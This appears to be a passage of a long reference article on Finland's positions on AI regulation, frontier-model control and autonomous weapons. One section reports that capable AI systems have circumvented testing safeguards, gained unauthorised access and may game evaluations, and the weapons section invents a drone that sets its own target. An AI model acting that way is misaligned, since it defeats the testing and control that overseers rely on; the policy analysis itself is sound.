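# Finland's positions on international AI governance, autonomous weapons and military AI

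## Human-centric AI and Finland's support for binding European rules

Finland, a Nordic republic of about 5.6 million people, shares a border of about 1,340 km with Russia. It joined the European Union in 1995 and NATO in April 2023. Its governments have argued for international rules on artificial intelligence while building AI into the country's own defence. The policy has four main ideas: human-centric AI under binding European law, international control of frontier AI, human control over weapons, and responsible military use. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and Finland joined a call on this subject in September 2026.

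Under Finland's constitution, the president directs foreign policy in cooperation with the government, while the government alone prepares Finland's position on EU decisions. Since most binding AI law in Europe is EU law, ministers have mattered more than the president on civilian AI. The government must also send Parliament any EU proposal on matters within Parliament's powers, and Parliament's Grand Committee then tells ministers what it expects of them. Ministers' letters to Parliament about these proposals are the best record of what Finland wanted from the EU's rules.

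International organisations differ in what they can decide. The EU passes laws that apply directly in every member state, although national security remains each member's responsibility. These laws usually need the approval of a qualified majority of governments and the European Parliament. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, drafts treaties that bind only the states that ratify them. At the UN, the General Assembly can recommend rules for AI and states can negotiate treaties, but no state has to join a treaty. NATO's members act by consensus and have agreed strategies and principles for military AI, but they don't pass laws together.

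### What the idea means

Human-centric AI is the European policy idea that AI should serve people and respect their rights, with humans able to oversee it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, traced its policy of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI to a strategy of April 2018. The phrase alone creates no obligations, and ethics guidelines, such as those an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019, only give companies voluntary advice.

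The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, turned the same idea into a legal duty. Under the proposal, the maker of a high-risk system had to design it so that a competent person could stop it safely and immediately, and could disregard or reverse its output. But a duty on the maker is different from a right that a person can enforce. If an AI system helped to reject someone's application for a benefit, a regulator might fine the maker over a missing stop function, but the applicant would be no better off without a way to challenge the decision. The Finnish Government's *Valtioneuvoston kirjelmä eduskunnalle komission ehdotuksesta Euroopan parlamentin ja neuvoston asetukseksi tekoälyn harmonisoiduksi* (2021), the letter that brought the proposal to Parliament, acknowledged this gap, noting that the proposal left appeals against AI decisions in public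 administration to other legislation.

### Two chairs in 2019

Finland held two rotating chairs within about a year, and both gave it a chance to promote the idea. From November 2018 to May 2019 it chaired the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body. In February 2019 it hosted a conference in Helsinki on the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the conference had no power to make decisions. The more important step came in May, when ministers met in Helsinki at the end of Finland's term and agreed to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The Council of Europe dates the start of work on its AI treaty to 2019, when it gave a new ad hoc committee the task of examining feasibility. Finland helped to get the question onto the agenda, but the decision belonged to all the member states and the treaty was drafted under later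 chairs.

Finland's EU Council presidency, from July to December 2019, produced no AI legislation. The presidency chairs ministers' meetings and steers negotiations, but only the Commission can propose such a law, and it did not do so until April 2021. Finland used the term to draw up principles for a human-centric data economy. These were the presidency's own text, and even formal Council conclusions are political commitments that are not legally enforceable. Its remaining role was to host meetings, including an informal one for defence ministers in August with AI on the agenda.

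### From voluntary labels to a regulation

In October 2020, before it supported binding law, Finland joined a group of governments that wanted to give soft law (declarations, principles and guidelines that are not legally binding) a large role. Mika Lintilä, then minister of economic affairs, signed *Innovative and Trustworthy AI* for Finland. This was a position paper by Denmark and 13 other EU member states on the Commission's coming proposal. Justicia's *EU nations call for ‘soft law solutions’ in future Artificial Intelligence regulation* (2020) noted that the approach could conflict with the position of Germany, which held the EU presidency at the time.

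The paper opposed regulation only in part. The ministers warned against burdensome requirements and wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". They favoured self-regulation and voluntary labels, including a European label that would show buyers which applications they could trust. But they offered soft law "as a supplement to existing legislation", and they accepted new legislation where existing law failed to cover a risk to individuals or society. Their concern was mostly how much AI such legislation would cover. For instance, they did not want a whole sector to count as risky without an assessment of both the severity and the likelihood of harm.

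Seven months later the same minister signed the Finnish Government's letter to Parliament on the AI Act. The Commission had proposed to classify AI by its use, so the same technology could be legal in one setting and illegal in another. A few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, would be banned. High-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, access to benefits and border control, would have to meet requirements on data quality, logging, accuracy and human oversight. Most other uses would remain unrestricted.

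The government backed this structure. It endorsed the human-centric approach by name, linked it to freedom, human dignity and privacy, and supported the aim that AI systems on the EU market should be safe and respect fundamental rights. It also supported supervised test environments where small firms could try out systems. However, the government kept parts of its 2020 position and again stressed the possibility of self-regulation.

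The Finnish government had many reservations about the proposal. It wanted a sharper definition of AI, precise and proportionate bans, and a clearer rule on when a system that only assists a human decision counts as high-risk. It also wanted obligations that small companies could realistically meet and room for Finland to organise its own supervisory authorities. Fines on public bodies were a particular problem because Finnish law at the time did not allow them. The government also thought that the requirement of human oversight, the part of the proposal closest to the human-centric idea, needed clarification.

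The government refined this position twice during the negotiations. The Finnish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *U-jatkokirje* (2022), a follow-up letter from October, asked that the AI Act exclude rule-based automation, meaning software that applies rules written by people and has no discretion. The ministry presented this as a matter of legal certainty, which is reasonable, since most people would not call a tax calculator AI. The government also had a domestic interest in the exclusion, because a month earlier it had sent Parliament a bill to allow rule-based automated decisions in public administration, and the exclusion would keep the AI Act from affecting it.

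By September 2023 the European Parliament had voted for a stricter text, and Finland had a new government under Prime Minister Petteri Orpo. In its programme, the government promised to push EU digital regulation in an enabling and balanced direction and to keep national additions to a minimum. In the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *U-jatkokirje* (2023), it asked negotiators to stay as close as possible to the text member states had agreed in December 2022. It objected in particular to a longer list of high-risk uses, partly because nobody had assessed the effects of the added uses.

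Finland's position on policing is the hardest to reconcile with the language of human-centric AI. The European Parliament wanted to ban real-time biometric identification in public places, and to let police use biometric identification on recordings only for certain serious crimes and with prior judicial permission. Finland wanted police to have both tools under strict conditions. It thought some searches of recordings should need no separate court decision, and its examples went beyond criminal investigation to the administration of permits. It preferred not to ban AI that infers emotions in law enforcement, but was willing to compromise. It was also wary of registering police, migration and border-control systems in a public EU database, because the entries might reveal sensitive information.

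The government's requests still required biometric identification to comply with the Finnish constitution, data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The dispute was therefore mainly about who checks that the police respect these rights, and when. Finland supported binding duties on companies but was also hesitant about new remedies for individuals. It wanted closer scrutiny of a proposed right to an explanation of AI's part in a decision. It also criticised a proposal to let people go to court when a supervisory authority was slow to act, which it thought fit poorly with Finland's own system of legal oversight.

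Foundation models, the large models on which others build products, were barely part of the 2021 debate. In 2023 Finland preferred a single set of rules for these models and general-purpose AI systems over a separate regime, and asked whether the duties should depend more on how people used a model. The final Act instead gave general-purpose models their own chapter, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk. Finland's 2023 preference is hard to reconcile with the September 2026 call on frontier models, unless Finland changed its mind.

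According to the Finnish Parliament (2023), its Constitutional Law Committee found that the government's follow-up letter lacked sufficient detail, given how much both the text and the technology had changed since 2021. The Grand Committee told the government to keep Parliament informed in good time.

Finland's ambassador nevertheless joined those of the other 26 member states in endorsing the compromise text on 2 February 2024. The Council gave its final approval in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most of its duties due to take effect in stages.

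In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package that would postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties and simplify other parts. The Orpo government's programme leans towards simplification, but it dates from 2023 and does not settle whether Finland should support a delay or which simplifications it should accept. In a paper on the omnibus, Spain, Slovenia and Denmark objected to treating sectoral laws, such as those on machinery and medical devices, as equivalent to the AI Act, because legislators had not designed them to deal with training data, algorithmic bias or human oversight of AI. A government that wants lighter paperwork could still agree with that objection, so one cannot infer Finland's vote from its general preference for enabling rules.

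### The Framework Convention and Finland's missing signature

The work that began in 2019 led to the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its parties must ensure that AI activities respect principles such as human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. They must assess risks repeatedly over a system's life, give affected people enough information to challenge a decision, provide a way to complain, and consider bans or moratoria on uses that are incompatible with human rights. Each party must also have an independent body to supervise compliance and must report to a conference of the parties.

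The treaty is binding, but the Finnish Government's letter to Parliament, *Valtioneuvoston kirjelmä eduskunnalle tekoälyä, ihmisoikeuksia, demokratiaa ja oikeusvaltioperiaatetta koskevasta Euroopan neuvoston puiteyleissopimuksesta* (2024), explains that it creates no new human rights and leaves its parties a good deal of discretion. Its principles apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party may either apply the principles or take "other appropriate measures". The government still welcomed the treaty and considered it important to agree common, binding rules within the Council of Europe.

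Finland has nevertheless not signed the Convention in its own name. The EU was among the first ten signatories that the Council of Europe announced in September 2024, but Finland was not. Finland is also absent from the October 2026 list of signatories in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database. That list includes the EU and 20 states, none of them EU members, which suggests that Finland's absence is due to how the EU joined rather than to any particular Finnish doubt.

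The legal question was who had the power to sign the Convention. The Commission held that it covered the same matters as the AI Act and therefore fell within the EU's exclusive competence. Finland initially considered it a mixed agreement, with some parts falling to the EU and others to the member states, and asked for a proper analysis of how competence was divided, including on national security. But the Finnish Government told Parliament that it could accept an EU-only agreement, to which Finland would not itself be a party, if most member states did. It pointed out that this would help the EU to sign on the opening day.

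The European Parliament consented to the treaty in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The vote was on concluding the treaty, not signing it as the headline says, since the EU had already signed in 2024 and signing does not require parliamentary consent. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

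Agreements that the EU concludes bind its member states as well as its institutions, so Finland will have to respect the Convention within the EU's field of competence even without signing it. The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026, Overheid.nl listed only the EU's ratification, which does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe. If EU countries continue not to join individually, the three will have to come from other member states, such as Norway, the United Kingdom or Ukraine.

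The AI Act is therefore the law that binds Finnish companies and authorities day to day. When the EU ratified the Convention, it declared that it would apply the Convention's principles to private actors through the Act, and relations among EU members follow EU rules in any case. The Finnish government therefore expected little separate legislation. The lack of a national signature does affect Finland's standing. The EU intends to cast 27 votes in the conference of the parties, one for each member state, and the plan is for the Commission to invite each country to send someone in the EU delegation. Finland would thus help to shape the common position but could not vote differently from it.

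### The military exemptions

Both the AI Act and the Convention exclude defence. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems in so far as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. Article 3(4) of the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024, treaty series no. 225) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

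Under Article 3(2) of the Convention, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The Convention sets no such condition for defence, though a state's other obligations still apply.

Finland wanted the wider exemption in the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes, and the Finnish Government asked for similar treatment for national security. The final Act includes this exemption, but Finland was one of several governments that wanted it, so its influence is hard to measure. When it set out its position in 2024, Finland did not ask for the Convention to cover defence.

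If the Finnish Defence Forces bought software that picks out vehicles in drone footage and proposes them as targets, and used it for nothing else, the AI Act would require no risk management, logs, accuracy testing or means for an operator to stop the system. The Convention would add no duty to assess the software's effects or to give anyone a remedy. If the police began using the same software to find a suspect's car, it would no longer be used exclusively for military purposes, and the Act would apply to the police use, with obligations that depend on its risk class. How strictly European law regulates an AI system therefore depends on the system's purpose, and military targeting, the use most likely to kill someone, is subject to the least AI-specific regulation.

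There is a good legal reason for this. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the draft decision to conclude the Convention, the Council of the European Union's *Neuvoston päätös (EU) 2025/…* (2025), rests on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market, which would be an unusual basis for rules about weapons. The Council of Europe's statute also excludes national defence. Military AI is still subject to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and to Finland's own constitution and legislation. But neither the AI Act nor the Convention turns those general obligations into specific requirements for military AI systems, such as how much an operator must understand before approving a target. If Finland wants international rules of that kind, it has to seek them at the UN or among its allies.

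## Nordic-Baltic cooperation and the call for international control of frontier AI

Finland has no company that builds frontier models, and its market is too small for a foreign developer to redesign a product to suit it. If its government wants rules for such companies, it needs support from other governments. In the EU, a law normally passes when 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the population, vote for it. The 14 governments behind the October 2020 paper on soft law could therefore have blocked an AI law together.

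The Nordic-Baltic Eight is an informal cooperation format for Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Sweden. Six of them are EU members, but those six together have only about 6% of the EU's population. For Finland, the region is mostly useful for running practical projects and finding the first supporters for larger initiatives.

### Civilian cooperation in the region

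In May 2018, ministers responsible for digital affairs in the eight Nordic-Baltic countries, the Faroe Islands and Åland signed a declaration on AI in the region. They agreed to improve AI skills, make more data available, and develop ethical guidelines on when and how to use AI. They wanted common technical standards and a prominent place for AI in EU digital policy, but promised to avoid unnecessary regulation of a fast-changing field.

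The declaration is soft law, and the ministers attached no budget or deadlines to it. Its effects are hard to separate from what the countries were doing anyway. Finland, for instance, had started its national AI programme the year before.

The declaration asked the Nordic Council of Ministers, the joint body of the Nordic governments, to support this cooperation. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are not members but take part in its work on digitalisation. An expert group later reviewed the cooperation for Nordic Innovation, an organisation under the Council. The group concluded in *Urgent call for Nordic collaboration on ethical AI and data management* that Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden all had national strategies stressing ethics and trust, but that the region lacked a unified approach, and it recommended five joint actions. This finding suggests that the 2018 declaration had achieved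 little coordination, although the group wanted a common strategy and so had some reason to stress the lack of one.

The most concrete result so far is New Nordics AI, a centre backed by the Nordic Council of Ministers that started work in 2025, when Finland held the Council's presidency. National organisations such as AI Sweden and AI Finland run it together. It helps companies and public bodies adopt AI responsibly but has no power to make rules.

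### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a much broader coalition. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) had 22 signatories at launch: leaders from 20 countries, plus Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo both signed for Finland.

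The signatories made three requests:

- They asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
- They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Countries in all regions should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
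- They asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders did not promise laws requiring every company to test its models, though only governments can impose such a requirement. They also did not define a capability threshold or ask for a pause in development. Stubb and Støre went a little further in their own comments. In the press release from Stubb's office, Tasavallan presidentti's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb went beyond exploring the idea of international bodies with these powers and urged UN members to act to create them. Støre added that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them.

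The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, were absent at launch, as were France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Six of the 20 signatories came from the Nordic-Baltic Eight, but the group did not act as a bloc, since Sweden and Lithuania did not sign. Sweden had held a general election eight days before the launch, which may explain its absence, but Lithuania had no such reason.

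The coalition was unusually varied. It included Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia, as well as Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. This matters because most countries have had little say in AI governance. According to *Even the digital world needs rules* (2024), an article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), 119 of the UN's 193 members belonged to none of the large AI governance initiatives, and only seven belonged to all of them.

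### The argument for international control

The leaders began their argument by pointing out that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They did not name the cases, but few people dispute that such incidents have happened.

These events, however, create a problem for the leaders' first request. If a model can get around the safeguards in a test, passing that test is weaker evidence that the model is safe. A developer could also lose control of a model during training or internal use, before any pre-release test. The best reply is that the requests work together. Outside evaluators with deep access are more likely to notice a model that is gaming a test, and shared incident reports can reveal problems the evaluators miss. Testing is therefore still useful, but it can't guarantee control.

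The leaders also argued that AI development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks, relying on warnings from scientists and company executives. Stubb's office also cited the UN secretary-general, who counts uncontrolled AI, the climate crisis and the inequality crisis as three existential risks to humanity. The case for independent evaluation doesn't depend on the executives' sincerity. They may have commercial motives, since dramatic warnings make their products sound powerful and strict rules may burden smaller rivals, but the evaluation would apply to their own models first. It would be sensible even if the pace of progress were only uncertain, because building an evaluation system takes years.

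The argument also assumes that national and regional rules are not enough, though the leaders mostly left this implicit. The AI Act already requires makers of the most capable models offered in the EU to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The strongest part of the case for going beyond European law is that the Act does not apply to a model that a company uses only inside its offices in California or Shenzhen, even if that model breaks into a computer in Helsinki.

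The hardest premise to defend is that a new institution could control frontier AI. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025, but neither can set binding standards or carry out inspections. In 2024 a UN advisory body that included the Finnish professor Petri Myllymäki considered an international AI agency and decided against recommending one at that stage. FCAI reported that the body's seven recommendations included an exchange on AI standards and a fund. Stubb and Støre's coalition has reopened the option of an international agency.

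People often compare such an institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Models are harder to track than uranium because anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them. Inspectors could still find and count the specialised chips in the large data centres needed to train a frontier model. But computing power doesn't show exactly what a model can do, so an institution that acts on capability thresholds would also need test results from inside the companies.

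The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, would have to cooperate for international control to work. Their rivalry does not rule this out, since the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the International Atomic Energy Agency when it began in 1957. The current signs are mixed. In September 2025 a White House adviser told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. China proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation that year, so its absence from the Stubb-Støre coalition does not mean it opposes every international body.

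Suppose an American company found that its new model could break into well-defended networks without help. If governments met all three requests, independent evaluators would confirm the result, the company would report it, and the institution would call a meeting of states. The states could then share defences or agree on restrictions. But the requests would not oblige the company to stop, or its government to make it stop. "Control" in the title is therefore an aim, while the requests are about testing, information and consultation.

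### Follow-up at the UN and in Paris

Støre had promised to promote the initiative during the UN's high-level week. The Security Council met on AI on 23 September, two days after the launch. The institution is still a proposal for UN members to explore.

The clearest follow-up came outside the UN, at a meeting French President Emmanuel Macron organised on 9 November. Stubb took part by video, according to an Agence France-Presse report relayed in Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories and cites the Security Council meeting and the September call among the efforts it builds on.

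France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed in Paris after missing the September launch. Of the original 20 countries, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed in Paris. Finland and Norway were the only signatories from the Nordic-Baltic Eight. Mistral AI was among the companies that signed, as were the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, although the US government had not signed. Google, Meta and all Chinese developers were absent.

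The Paris declaration is weaker than the September request on independent testing. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them more discretion than a mandatory test would. The declaration also goes beyond the request, because developers promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This addresses the gap left by testing only before release, but the declaration does not specify who decides when to use the mechanisms.

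The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to build a public repository. They also recognised the value of timely reports on serious cyber and AI control incidents, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories relied on existing networks and national authorities, and did not take up the idea of a new international institution.

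Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks teeth. That is a fair description of its legal force, since it contains no penalties. It could still matter if governments write its commitments into law or if companies fear the embarrassment of breaking a public promise. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), the United Kingdom wants to take international AI standards to the G20, which includes both the United States and China, in 2027.

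### Security and competitiveness at the foreign ministry

The Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland set four aims in *Finland's priorities for international technology policy*: secure technology, growth for Finnish technology companies, a rules-based system better able to manage technological risks, and sustainable development. Control of AI falls mostly under the third aim, while the others cover matters such as export controls, supply chains, new markets and digital projects in developing countries.

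The ministry treats rules and growth as compatible. It argues that a state's technological skill and economic strength affect its ability to shape international rules. It also expects Finnish companies to benefit when other countries bring their regulation closer to the EU's, presumably because a company can then sell the same product in more places. This is a commercial reason to support common standards, separate from the fear of losing control of AI.

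The ministry's choice of partners shows where the two agendas could conflict. Its priority countries for technology partnerships outside the EU are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Canada, Australia and Singapore joined the September call at launch, and Japan and the United Kingdom signed in Paris. The United States and South Korea did neither. In June 2026, Finland also took part in a Washington summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI and technology supply chains. Valtioneuvosto's *Suomi osallistuu tekoälyä ja luotettavia teknologiatoimitusketjuja käsittelevään Pax Silica-huippukokoukseen* (2026) describes its purpose as closer cooperation between companies, investment and innovation. Finland therefore has reasons to avoid a dispute with the United States over an AI institution.

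Foreign Minister Elina Valtonen has made AI a regular part of her work. On 13 March 2025, her ministry and Aalto University held the Helsinki Roundtable on AI and International Security. According to European Interest's *High-level event on artificial intelligence and international security in Finland*, the organisers wanted to examine AI's effects on global security and strengthen cooperation among democracies. The roundtable was a discussion among invited guests from politics, business and research, whom Valtonen welcomed in her *Opening Remarks by Minister Elina Valtonen at the Helsinki Roundtable* (2025). The coalition of September 2026, by contrast, asked governments to act and included several countries that are not democracies.

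Valtonen has had a special representative for international technology issues since August 2025, according to the government's project register (Hankeikkuna, 2025). In September 2026 she spoke at Chatham House, a London think tank, which had announced the event as a discussion of whether Europe can compete in the age of AI. She called for "confidence as capability", meaning that Europe should be able to choose its own course. The summary by the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, *Foreign Minister Valtonen*, also lists AI governance among Finland's goals. Valtonen focused on Europe's strength, while Stubb and Støre focused on the risks of the models themselves.

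### The expert group's advice

Also in September, Valtonen appointed an independent group to study what AI means for Finland's foreign and security policy. According to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group*, its mandate focused on the security of Finland and Europe and on strategic competitiveness. Patrik Gayer, an executive at the Finnish company NestAI, chaired the group. The other members were a mix of academics, policy experts and technology executives: Luis Garicano, Samuel Kaski, Vili Lehdonvirta, Mårten Mickos, Janka Oertel, Peter Sarlin and Meredith Whittaker.

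The group delivered its report, *AI, Geopolitics and Finland*, on 30 November 2026. Its best-known recommendation, reported in Demokraatti's *Tuore tekoälyraportti kehottaa Suomea valmistelemaan 50 aluetta datakeskushankkeille* (2026), is that Finland prepare 50 sites for lease to data-centre projects, large and small. Developers currently have to negotiate with several authorities separately. The group proposed a team in the Prime Minister's Office with a mandate to negotiate with municipalities, set up with the ministry responsible for technology policy, the grid operator Fingrid and the trade promotion agency Business Finland.

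The group reasons that Finland has what builders of AI infrastructure lack, including a strong grid, clean power, a cool climate and land. Demand for computing power exceeds supply, so companies build wherever they can build fastest. The group considers Finland's advantage temporary. It nevertheless advised against using discounted electricity to attract projects, which would leave Finnish taxpayers or other customers paying for the discount.

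In its foreign policy advice, the group also urged the Finnish government to work with companies and researchers to anticipate where AI development and bottlenecks in global supply chains are heading. A country that controls something others need has more bargaining power than one that only buys AI services. The group compared this planning with the industrial policy of the 1970s and 1980s, which helped prepare for Finland's success in mobile networks, and warned against relying on current strengths. It also recommended continued investment in infrastructure, skills and innovation.

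None of this is government policy yet. Valtonen welcomed the idea that stronger Finnish expertise would give the country more influence over AI, and said that AI should remain under human control, but neither statement commits the government to 50 sites. Orpo had also commissioned a separate report on AI in public administration from the executive Arto Tenhunen, who delivered it in October. According to Demokraatti's *HS* (2026), which relayed reporting by the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat*, the report was critical of Finland's current AI policy and data-centre investments. The Prime Minister's Office had not published it by 11 November and denied shelving it, saying it was unfinished.

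### Where control and competitiveness meet

For now, the two agendas are mostly compatible. The strictest duties in the September call would fall on frontier developers, none of them Finnish, while Finnish companies could gain from common standards and trusted evaluation. Technical expertise would also help Finland judge other countries' safety claims and contribute evaluators. If an international institution ever had to verify how companies use large data centres, a country that hosted some of them could offer access that others could not.

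The expert group wants Finland to win projects through speed, while Støre wants frontier development to go no faster than people can control. These aims would conflict when controls cause delays. If Finland required data-centre tenants to admit international inspectors, or to suspend a training run after a serious incident, some developers might choose a country with fewer conditions. A common rule among host countries would reduce that risk, so Finland has a competitive reason to want the standards that Stubb and Støre called for. Without such a rule, the government would have to decide whether to impose its own conditions and risk losing some investment.

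## Human control over weapons: Finland's position on lethal autonomous weapons

Because the AI Act and the Framework Convention leave out defence, Finland has pursued rules on AI in weapons through separate talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). These weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. States have no common definition of LAWS, although their experts agreed on a working description for the first time in September 2026.

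*Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, distinguishes three levels of human control. A human "in the loop" must approve each use of lethal force. A human "on the loop" watches the weapon and can intervene. With humans "out of the loop", nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. An ordinary remote-controlled drone is not a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), because a person chooses its target. A LAWS doesn't need AI, since it can follow a fixed sequence of steps. Armies want autonomy partly because it lets a weapon keep working when jamming cuts its radio link.

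### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law already applies to lethal autonomous weapons, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to check their targets, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

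People have to make these judgments, and with autonomous weapons they have to make them earlier. Unlike soldiers firing rifles, who judge the scene in front of them, soldiers who launch an autonomous weapon have to judge in advance what it will encounter, perhaps an hour later and out of their sight.

States discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The CCW is a framework, and its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. One of these protocols, which banned blinding lasers, is a precedent for banning a weapon before armies adopt it. But the parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

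The CCW parties have discussed LAWS since 2014 and created a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. In 2023 they gave the group three years to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, combined states' proposals into a draft called the "rolling text" and revised it from session to session.

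### Finland's two tiers

The fullest account of Finland's position is its two-page submission to the UN Secretary-General from May 2024. Finland (2024) said it was vital that humans retain the decision on the use of force. It also wanted states to be able to develop lawful weapons for their own defence.

Finland supported a two-tier approach. In the usual version, states prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate all others. Finland's first tier would instead outlaw systems that operate with no human involvement at all and outside a responsible human chain of command. By this it meant systems able to set their own objectives, or to change or carry out their programme or mission without human validation.

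The second tier would regulate every other weapon with autonomous functions. States would have to ensure appropriate human involvement and accountability, test the weapons, make their operation transparent and foreseeable, review their legality and reduce risks. These duties would apply from development and purchase through deployment. A weapon in this tier could still be illegal, because Finland considers any system that cannot comply with international humanitarian law to be already prohibited.

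In a footnote, Finland defined autonomy as the ability to perform given tasks "in a self-sufficient and self-governing manner", including the freedom to plan those tasks. It then required a "specific and limited mission framework". Humans must set the targets and the limits on area and time, and must approve any substantial change. The weapon must also behave foreseeably. If these conditions ensure compliance with the law, Finland wrote, meaningful human involvement "does not always require constant human-machine connection".

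Finland's version of human control is therefore mostly control in advance. A person decides what type of target the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and the weapon selects the individual target. Humans "retain the decision on the use of force" only if choosing a type of target counts as making that decision.

A person who launches a weapon that searches for its own targets can reasonably be said to have made the decision to attack. Artillery crews often fire at an area without seeing who is in it, and few people would deny that the crew made the decision. But a shell lands within a minute or so, roughly where the crew aimed it. A weapon that searches for an hour selects from objects the crew has never seen, so the crew knows much less about what it is attacking.

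### Three constructed cases

The following cases are invented to test Finland's definitions.

Suppose a Finnish brigade launches a drone to destroy rocket launchers in 20 square kilometres of forest within 30 minutes. Jamming cuts its link to the operators after five minutes, and the drone attacks a launcher 15 minutes later. This drone belongs in the second tier because humans set its targets, area and time, and Finland does not require a constant link.

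The doubt is about precaution, because if a family had parked beside the launcher after the link failed, an operator with a working connection could have called off the attack. Finland said that compliance with the law must have "otherwise been ensured", but it did not say how. The brigade could choose an area without civilians, keep the mission short, or use a drone that aborts when it detects a civilian vehicle. But Finland gave no maximum size or duration, so a three-day search could count as "limited".

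Now suppose the drone finds no launchers, and its software calculates that destroying a fuel depot outside the area would hurt the enemy more. It flies there and attacks. This drone belongs in the first tier because it set its own objective and left its mission framework without human approval.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. Finland allows a weapon to plan its own tasks and requires human approval only for substantial changes. A new route is clearly planning, but following a launcher 200 metres past the boundary could be planning or a substantial change. The main wording of the ban is also a problem. Soldiers launched this drone under orders, so it did not operate entirely without human involvement or outside a chain of command. On a strict reading, the ban would cover almost no real weapon, because someone nearly always switches the weapon on. Finland's explanation in brackets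 supports a broader reading, in which the ability to set objectives is enough for the ban to apply. The broader reading makes more sense, but it raises the question of whether to ban a weapon whose users have disabled this ability.

The last example is an automatic gun that guards an air base. Its crew has set it to fire at any object with a certain size, speed and heading, and nobody approves the individual shots. The gun probably belongs in the second tier, because people wrote the profile and the gun cannot change it. Finland's phrase about "executing" a programme without human validation more likely means that people must approve the programme before use than that they must approve every shot. Requiring approval of every shot would ban not only such guns but also the jammed drone, which contradicts the footnote.

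The gun may not count as autonomous under Finland's definition, because it reacts to a signal without planning. In that case, the second-tier duties would not apply to it, but international humanitarian law still would.

The risk to people the law protects also depends heavily on the profile. A gun that fires at fast incoming objects will rarely hit a civilian. One that fires at human shapes near a fence may fail to detect that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, and therefore legally protected. Sri Lanka, Palestine and others want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Finland's submission contains no such ban, so only the general rules would apply to a gun that targets people.

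### How the position formed

Finland's early work focused on definitions, including a 2018 working paper with Estonia on how to categorise LAWS technically and legally. In 2019, Prime Minister Antti Rinne's government programme went much further and aimed to ban the development and production of weapons systems based on AI. Read literally, this would have covered even an AI-guided missile for which a person had approved every target.

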